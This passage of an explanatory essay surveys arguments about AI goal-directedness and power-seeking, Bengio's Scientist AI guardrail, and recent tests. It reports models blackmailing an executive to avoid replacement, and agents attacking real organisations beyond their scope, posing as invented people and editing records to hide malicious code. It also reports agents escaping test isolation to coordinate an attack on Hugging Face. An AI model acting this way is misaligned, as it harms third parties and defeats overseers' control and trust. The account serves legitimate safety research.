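probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

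Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, among networks with random initial settings. *C* is the factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The paper argues that both quantities are small, because few random networks would make exactly the mistakes that a harmful plan needs, and training that ignores consequences would not favor those networks. The theorem does not give the values of these quantities, however. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the Predictor overlooks danger on 20 questions. If it overlooked each one independently with a probability of one in ten, the chance of missing all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But one false belief, such as that a certain laboratory's requests are always legitimate, could cause all 20 errors, which would make dangerous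 Predictors much less rare.

The proof also measures safety against the probabilities that the data support, and the data may leave out a hazard. It doesn't cover people who misuse the system, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no algorithm.

### What LawZero and others have built

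Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It had $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* He told Fortune (2026) in January that he was now "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals. The formal argument followed in the summer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. It also says LawZero is now researching agentic extensions of the system, which the proof does not cover.

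Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that in July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and no settled product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip-maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. So far only a design and a proof are public, with no results from a full Scientist AI.

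Ordinary models provide some indirect evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven leading language models already give consistent probabilities without Scientist AI training. For each problem, he asked a model in separate conversations for the probability of an event, of each hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. With the flooded road, this would mean asking about the accident, the depth of the water, and an accident at each depth. If the answers are consistent, the probability of the event should equal the average of its probabilities given each cause, weighted by the probability of each cause.

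OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 contradicted themselves more, and rewording the questions did not remove the contradictions. Every model did almost perfectly on plain calculations. The largest gaps appeared when a model had to combine several linked claims from verbal descriptions, which is closer to what a guardrail would face.

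In all seven models, larger contradictions went with larger errors, so a guardrail could use contradictions as a warning even when nobody knows the right answer. The good scores of two ordinary models suggest that the kind of consistency Scientist AI needs is achievable, but also that developers may get much of it without LawZero's new training method. Consistency does not establish honesty, because a model can be consistently wrong.

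### Advice that misleads and plans that create agents

Even a system that only gives advice can do harm. Stuart Armstrong, who has written on containing AI, observed that a tool's summary of a plan might omit the drawback that matters most to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible. For example, a route planner that displays only travel times would not show that the fastest road is flooded. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that a question-answering system might steer its users towards easy questions, or simplify or control the world to make it easier to predict.

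Scientist AI addresses deliberate manipulation by removing the reward for it. Its guardrail can also treat releasing an answer as an action and withhold the answer if it looks dangerous. Innocent omissions are harder to prevent, since an answer can be correct and still leave out something important that nobody asked about. The Explainer helps by stating the theories behind an answer, so readers can question them. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain knowledge that it can't express in words, so inspecting its stated reasoning could miss something.

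Armstrong's other argument, in *Tools want to become agents*, concerns tools that recommend plans. Suppose a user asks for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user has. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets more intelligent. The recommendation need not be explicit. A complicated plan might copy the software into an agent as a side effect, or have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

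One commenter replied that a tool does what it is told and then stops, and gave the example that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that even if the program stops after suggesting a plan, the plan may still create an agent. Another commenter thought that future tools would develop gradually from earlier ones that had never suggested such plans. Armstrong agreed that he had shown the effect only in a toy example, and that finding out how far it generalises was a much longer project.

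The argument applies only to a system that searches for the best plan and includes itself among the means. A Scientist AI that estimates the risk of someone else's plan does neither. Its users could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next step. Bengio and colleagues would try to prevent this through guardrails, security measures and law. A person can read a planning tool's plan and refuse it, provided the plan is short and clear enough for them to see what it would create.

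### Whether agents also learn and reason better

Karnofsky's separation of calculation from execution suggests that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent, because the ability to choose actions also improves learning and reasoning. Gwern also argues that agents will be more useful commercially.

Gwern offers a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can match a tool by taking no actions except communicating, and it can do better where other actions help. The proof holds for the best possible agent and the best possible tool, since adding options cannot make the best option worse. It does not show that a developer with a limited budget will get an agent that performs as well as a tool. A route planner that considers every lane in the country has the best motorway route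 among its options, but after one second of searching it may return a worse route than a planner that considers only motorways. Gwern partly acknowledges this gap by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also compares only performance, and an agent that could behave like a tool may not do so when other behaviour better serves its objective.

His evidence about learning is stronger. A system that learns to tell cats from dogs gains little from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, and would do better if it could ask for more cats. Choosing its own examples can greatly reduce the number a system needs. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point to within about one degree, and knows the answer is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it picks test temperatures at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it tests the middle of the remaining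 range each time and discards the half that cannot contain the answer, it needs ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Choosing how long to compute helps in a similar way, because the system can spend more effort on hard questions.

Some skills may be impossible to learn without acting. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from, but an arm that repeats and adjusts its best attempts can improve. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

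However, Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of its input to concentrate on, and ordinary predictors make that choice too. The rule that halves a temperature range has no preferences about the world, and a laboratory technician could run the ten tests. Bengio and colleagues argue that researchers can use a Scientist AI's probabilities to choose informative experiments, without training an agent by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo did need to act, but only inside a board game. These cases suggest that much of the benefit of choosing data is available without a general agent that pursues goals in the world.

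These designs slow the system down. If people carry out each experiment, the system has to wait for them, and under consequence invariance it can't learn from its deployed answers until the next training run. Developers could connect the experiment-chooser directly to a laboratory, but the combined system would then act in the world to gain information, and more equipment would help it do so.

A competing view holds that tools and agents will specialise, with prediction on static data supplying most of the intelligence. Its supporters say that next-word prediction took 99.9% of the computation used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that a light adaptation turned the result into a chatbot. But GPT-3.5 belongs to an older generation of models, and more of the recent gains have come from training after the prediction stage. The share of computation also doesn't measure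 how much prediction contributes to a model's ability, since a small amount of further training can unlock skills that prediction alone did not.

### What would show that a non-agentic system can compete

This disagreement matters even if society builds agents anyway and uses Scientist AI only to monitor them. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If Gwern is right that agents learn better, the guardrail will tend to fall behind. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

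A convincing demonstration would compare a Scientist AI with an agent trained on similar data with similar computing power. The Scientist AI should forecast events that occur after training as accurately as the agent does. Research teams that use it to choose experiments should make discoveries at about the same speed and total cost as teams that let an agent run the laboratory. These results would also have to hold at larger scales, because Gwern expects agents' advantage to grow with computing power and dataset size.

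A guardrail needs a different test, in which a strong agent tries to get harmful actions past it. The guardrail should stop nearly all of them while letting ordinary work continue, which is hard because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, and the guardrail catches 9 of them but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It would block about 500 harmless actions, and a company that had to review every blocked action would be tempted to switch the guardrail off.

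## Why sceptics doubt that intelligence brings dangerous goals

The off-switch calculations assumed an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value. Some researchers have argued that any highly intelligent system would end up acting this way, whatever its designers intended. Sceptics doubt this, and also doubt that such an agent would need to seek power over people.

### The coherence argument

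The argument starts with a traveller who prefers train to bus, bus to taxi and taxi to train. If she holds a bus ticket and pays £1 for each swap, she will trade it for a train ticket, then a taxi voucher, then a bus ticket again, and be £3 poorer. Anyone who knows her preferences can repeat the trades until her money runs out. Economists call this a money pump. *There are no coherence theorems* calls her strategy dominated, because keeping the bus ticket would have been better in a respect she cares about and worse in none.

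Preferences without such cycles are *transitive*. Decision theorists add three more conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is too low.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

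In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. That means an observer can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose a more consistent traveller likes the train best and the taxi least, and is indifferent between a bus ticket and a lottery with a 70% chance of the train and a 30% chance of the taxi. If the train has a utility of 1 and the taxi 0, the bus has a utility of 0.7, and she will prefer a lottery with a higher chance of the train to the bus.

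The coherence argument applies this theorem to AI. On this argument, developers will remove wasteful habits, so a highly capable system will meet the theorem's conditions and act as if it maximised expected utility. It will then have reason to pursue the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. But the theorem covers only agents that meet its conditions, and does not show that all others face sure losses. *There are no coherence theorems* criticises the belief that it does as an error left uncorrected for more than a decade.

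### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah objects that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. The inconsistent traveller can be a maximiser too. If she wanted a train ticket at noon, a taxi voucher at one o'clock and a bus ticket at two, she paid £3 for exactly what she wanted. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that because any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

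Shah also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI predicts everything perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But the theorem's conditions about gambles are irrelevant in that world, which leaves little more than transitivity, the requirement that an AI that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. That gives very little reason to predict a catastrophe.

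The commenter accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses a connection between coherence and goals. The twitching robot's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so it is useless for predicting the next one. A system whose behaviour can be predicted from a simple utility function will usually look goal-directed. Shah agrees that the argument works for an agent that cares about simple things, but in that case goal-directedness is an assumption rather than a result of the theorem.

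Other defenders of the argument think training justifies the assumption. Reinforcement learning often scores a system on outcomes, so a system that keeps returning to where it started scores badly, and training weakens any tendency to do so. This is a good reason to expect a programming agent to have the goal of passing its tests, but it depends on how developers train systems rather than on what rationality requires.

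Once we know that a system cares about particular outcomes, coherence does constrain its behaviour. Suppose a delivery agent cares only about how many parcels it delivers and how much fuel it uses. If it uses three litres to deliver an extra parcel in the morning but refuses to use two litres to deliver one in the afternoon, it uses a litre more than it needs to for the same number of parcels. A capable agent should stop doing this, but the calculation doesn't show whether the agent cares about parcels in the first place.

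### How strongly AI would avoid exploitation

Pressure to be coherent could still make systems that already have some goals more goal-directed. Katja Grace (2021) defended this weaker claim against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that any behaviour can be coherent, but suggests that systems will probably look more goal-directed as they become more coherent. In its example, a creature has no clear preference about buying a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls. If the creature became consistent, it would be more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a taste for some elaborate sequence of purchases.

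An agent under pressure to make its preferences consistent may not fully succeed. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. The agent notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Grace suspects that such repairs usually work better than this, but she doesn't know.

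The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid exploitation completely. No known money pump exploits agents that violate continuity, one of the four conditions. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.0001% risk of it. The agent gets something for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed, even if the choice looks foolish.

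Being exploitable in theory also does little harm unless somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Real swindlers mostly rely on false information or superior knowledge, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Developers might therefore protect a system better by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences consistent. Full consistency also takes a great deal of computation, because the agent has to compare enormous numbers of possible outcomes.

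Institutions can succeed even when their preferences are inconsistent. Suppose three company directors choose travel arrangements by majority vote. One ranks the options train, bus, taxi; another ranks them bus, taxi, train; and the third ranks them taxi, train, bus. Each director is consistent, but the board's preferences form a cycle, because it prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the taxi and the taxi to the train. Bales points out that companies keep using majority votes in a highly competitive market, so either the cycles do them little harm or voting has benefits that make up for it.

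Bales still expects development to push AI towards expected-utility maximisation, particularly in situations that a system often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. But researchers would need to know what sort of goals the system is likely to have before they could predict anything useful from this. He suggests studying current training methods for clues.

### A theorem about staying switched on

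In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical result that seems to apply even when we know very little about an agent's goals. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among 99 others. If we assign values to the 100 outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. An agent that always gets its favourite outcome will therefore avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

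The theorem doesn't require every set of values to be equally likely. Suppose there are three outcomes (shutdown, A and B) and an agent values one at 5, one at 3 and one at 1. There are six ways to match the values to the outcomes. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four. Whatever values we start with, at least as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" goals favour keeping options open.

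Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as roughly the value of the best future it can reach, averaged over the goals it might have. If we draw the values in the larger example uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has an average value of 0.5, while the best of the 99 alternatives averages 0.99, so staying on gives the agent more power. They conjectured that agents that give enough weight to the future would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents around them.

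### From staying on to taking over

An agent could resist shutdown without trying to take over the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that debates about AI risk often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

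Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI's other values could restrain it in the same way. Carlsmith's employee has scruples too, though in that example a near-certain chance of success outweighed them. The danger therefore depends largely on how badly an AI's values diverge from ours. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would hardly threaten humanity. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about one thing that nothing else mattered.

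Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that agents would disempower people, because under its definition of power, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to save them. Keeping options open doesn't obviously require disempowering people either. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

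Thorstad also questions what we can learn by counting outcomes. He imagines designers who replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 990 outcomes, alongside the 99 ways of staying on in the earlier example. With random values, the agent's favourite outcome is in Dreamland 990 times out of 1,089, or about 91% of the time. If real agents behaved like this, engineers would have an easy way to make them harmless. But a sensible agent would more likely see that 990 ways of counting sheep are much the same. In that case, the number of outcomes doesn't determine what it will do, and the original count of 99 to 1 is weak evidence about whether it would resist shutdown.

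Thorstad's last objection is that the theorem leaves out training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Listing more crimes, such as blackmail and murder, adds many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Training can similarly make some values far more likely than others. If it made an agent 10,000 times as likely to favour shutdown as to favour any one of 99 alternatives, the agent would choose shutdown about 99% of the time.

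This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from the number of goals it might have had. It is weaker against the earlier off-switch calculation, which assumed only that the agent cared enough about a task it could not finish while switched off, not that its values were random. Training could produce such an agent, since it often rewards agents for finishing tasks.

Thorstad doubts that training would produce values bad enough for a catastrophe. Many of the known cases of goals going wrong involve very simple systems, like the agent that ran past the coin, and he expects broader training to make such errors rarer. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. That shows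 it could recognise a terrible plan when somebody described one, but not how an agent would behave after training that rewarded results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could presumably have explained why a program should not simply return the values its tests expect, but it sometimes wrote such programs.

### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built around language models are much easier to align. Their "language agents" keep their beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences in a file, which a language model uses to decide what to do. They describe an experiment in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the other residents for their votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing his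 chances.

Using plain language could help avoid both ways that training produces the wrong goal. In an older experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one and rely on the model's common sense. In another experiment, an agent trained to open chests also learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them even when it had more than it needed. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop when it has enough. People could also read its plans and intervene before it carried out a dangerous one.

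Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used Carlsmith's estimates to illustrate how much this might matter. The estimates here are conditional on somebody having built artificial general intelligence, and each row gives the probability of a step if the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
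| Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The reductions are the philosophers' own judgements, and they depend on the agent actually pursuing its written goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought a language model would have little opportunity to pursue a different goal in secret, because nobody would tell it that its answers controlled an agent. That assumption no longer fits, because developers now train models specifically to use tools and complete tasks. What a model learns from that training affects how it responds to the goal written in the file.

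An agent's written reasons can also be incomplete. Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the question sometimes swayed the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but the models' explanations didn't mention it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did not see this problem when they tried similar questions on GPT-4, and they proposed having a second model check each plan for danger. Plain-language goals make it easier to tell an agent what we want, and a readable plan gives people something to check, but neither guarantees that the agent will do what it has written.

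### Useful work without consistent goals

Grace questions whether useful systems need to be consistent maximisers. No physical system can maximise expected utility perfectly, because the calculations are too large, so she thinks of goal-directedness as a spectrum. A thermostat is near the low end, while a system near the high end renovates the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire just to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

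Many useful systems could be much less goal-directed than that. Grace imagines a household robot controlled by a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules it could reliably tidy a house, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy it, and no rule would lead it to think about improving itself. A more sophisticated system might act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would forecast sales and plan strategy, but it would not try to manipulate everybody's brains, because people in that job don't.

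Nate Soares replied that narrow systems of this kind can exist but won't matter. He is partly right about the household robot. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from finding ways around obstacles, and the robot would get stuck whenever it met one that its rules didn't cover. His reply is less convincing for the Walmart system, because human managers solve new problems every day without trying to take over the world. Flexibility alone therefore does not imply unlimited ambition.

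Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, since a future designed without regard for boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, and notes that AI systems that learn from photographs produce convincing faces. They might learn human values just as well. Soares answered that the image such a system rates as the *most* face-like may not look human. The disagreement again depends on how hard the system optimises. A system that imitates typical examples stays close to what it has learned, but one that searches for the highest possible score may end up far from any example, where small errors in its values matter much more.

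In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers some of Grace's counterarguments and that the rest no longer apply if we state the case for AI risk slightly differently. They think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Grace presented her counterarguments as gaps in the case for AI risk, and thought some could probably be filled.

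### Building goal-directed systems on purpose

Most of these critics don't rule out that people will build goal-directed systems deliberately. Shah already expected economic pressure to favour such systems. He now thinks they are more likely, because he sees a better chance that reinforcement learning with large neural networks will produce powerful AI. He recommends working on how to align goal-directed systems while also looking for alternatives to them.

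Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect companies to want language agents because they can plan and are easy to instruct. They concede that it may be safer not to build agents, though they worry that systems designed only to answer questions could develop goals unexpectedly. Grace accepts that people might intentionally train AI systems to have long-term goals. She argues that the market may stop short of extreme goal-directedness, but even then it could produce more agency than would be best for society.

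Thorstad's objection would still apply to a system deliberately built to pursue a goal. Even if its designers made it able to plan and strongly driven to get results, he would want evidence that its training had also made it willing to disempower people to get them.

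## What tests and incidents show about agents exceeding their instructions

Researchers now have some of the evidence Thorstad wanted about what training does to an agent's values. It comes from experiments and from tests in which agents attacked real organisations, and it bears on whether and why trained agents pursue outcomes nobody asked for.

### Measuring how goal-directed a model is

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They estimate a model's abilities from smaller tasks, work out how well a model with those abilities should do on a larger task that combines them, and compare this with its actual performance.

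Everitt and colleagues measured how much of its ability a model uses towards an assigned goal. Suppose an agent must find the fastest of ten journeys. Choosing at random would score 10 out of 100, but the agent can look up and compare timetables reliably, so it should score 90. If it checks only three journeys and scores 50, it has used half of its ability, because (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5. Most models were not fully goal-directed on the study's four tasks, which gives some support to Grace's view that useful systems can fall well short of consistent maximisation. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the tasks did not measure whether a model would break rules to reach its goal.

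*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. The paper splits each model's error into bias, the part that recurs every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next.

Suppose three agents each try four times to book a taxi for 9:00, and we measure each error in minutes. An agent's average squared error is the sum of its squared bias (the square of its average error) and its variance (how much its errors vary between attempts).

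| Agent | Bookings | Bias squared | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:28, 9:30, 9:30, 9:32 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| B | 8:30, 9:30, 8:30, 9:30 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| C | 9:00, 10:00, 9:00, 10:00 | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Agent A behaves as if it had the wrong target, while Agent B's behavior varies but aims at the right target on average. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. It rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others.

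If long tasks mostly produce inconsistent errors, an agent steadily pursuing the wrong goal for weeks is a less likely failure. But error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise while the consistent part, squared bias, grows too. If squared bias doubles from 100 to 200 on longer tasks and variance goes from 100 to 600, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. The measure also covers only the outcome of the task, so an agent that finds the right answer by breaking into somebody else's computer counts as making no error.

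### Four explanations for overstepping

When an agent does exceed its instructions, at least four explanations are possible, and several may apply at once.

- *A stable goal of its own*: the agent has an objective that nobody assigned and that persists from one task to the next.
- *Overzealous pursuit of the task*: the agent is trying to do what people asked, but treats limits as obstacles.
- *Seeking a higher score*: the agent aims at whatever it expects a grader to reward, whether or not this completes the task.
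- *A misconfigured test*: the instructions were unclear, the task was impossible, or the agent had reason to think that nothing in the test was real.

The remedy depends on why the agent exceeded its instructions. If the test was faulty, testers can fix it. If the agent was seeking a high score, developers need to improve grading during training. If it was overzealous, they need to train it with rewards for respecting limits. An agent with a stable goal of its own might keep pursuing that goal even after all these fixes.

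### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, covering 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. It then read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Although nobody had suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

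Anthropic also found that either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals could be enough to make the models act harmfully. The models did nothing harmful in a control condition with neither.

Critics called the scenario contrived because the emails contained little besides the material for blackmail and the plot left the model few other ways to respond. A model trained on a lot of fiction might recognise such a plot and continue it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had limited the model's options and placed the important facts close together, and said it knew of no similar case in real use.

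In a further experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it harder to argue that the model was only playing along with what it saw as a test. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so some other difference between the runs may explain both what it wrote and what it did.

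The runs in which the model faced only a threat of replacement are the best evidence here that it had a goal of its own, because the company had not asked it to stay in operation. However, a model imitating a threatened character would also be expected to behave this way. The runs with a conflict of goals are consistent with a model pursuing an instruction too zealously. Score-seeking is a weaker explanation, since the scenario had no visible grader. One scenario cannot show whether a model's goal is stable, and developers have since replaced these models several times.

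### The AI Security Institute's cyber tests

In more recent tests, the harm was unplanned. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven advanced models on simulated computer networks in July 2026. Each agent had to break into a network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

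| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought several cases came close to causing some.

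The percentages are rough guides to how often a model would do this. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used public messages and materials which that agent had left. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such conduct is elsewhere. On the day AISI published, a second testing organisation reported further cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

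Faults in the test explain some of this behavior. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the prompt also named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. However, some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so they may have believed that the targets of some attacks were fictional.

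AISI attributes the deception to persistence. The agent kept looking for ways to complete the task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. This explanation fits the evidence well and doesn't require the agent to have had any goal beyond the assigned one. But retrieving the data was both the task and the way to score, so the episode doesn't show whether the agent was overzealous about the task or trying to score.

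AISI later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in an environment where even the outside targets were simulated, so the agent could overstep without affecting anyone. Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

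In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI presents Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of AISI's runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. The completion rates would be about 6.3% and 29.2%, even though the models were equally willing. AISI's figures show that Astra is more dangerous when it oversteps in that environment, but only the rate of attempts would show whether it oversteps more readily. The two organisations also used different tasks, and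 an agent that keeps to an explicitly named target may behave differently when the limits are only implied.

Such disagreements seem to be common. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 tests of agents' behaviour and ran twelve models on four of them. They measured how far the four tests agreed on which models were safest, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10, and chance alone would produce at least that much agreement 94% of the time. The tests covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals, so a model may in fact be safe in one of these areas and unsafe in another. Li and colleagues also found that the realism of the environment affects how safe a model appears. A 0% rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent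 will behave on a different one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case began in another cyber test, inside OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI agents, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

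The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit a given security flaw in a piece of software. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data the software protects. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, with some of its usual safeguards off, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

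On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on its production systems, gained administrator-level access to parts of them, and downloaded private code. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

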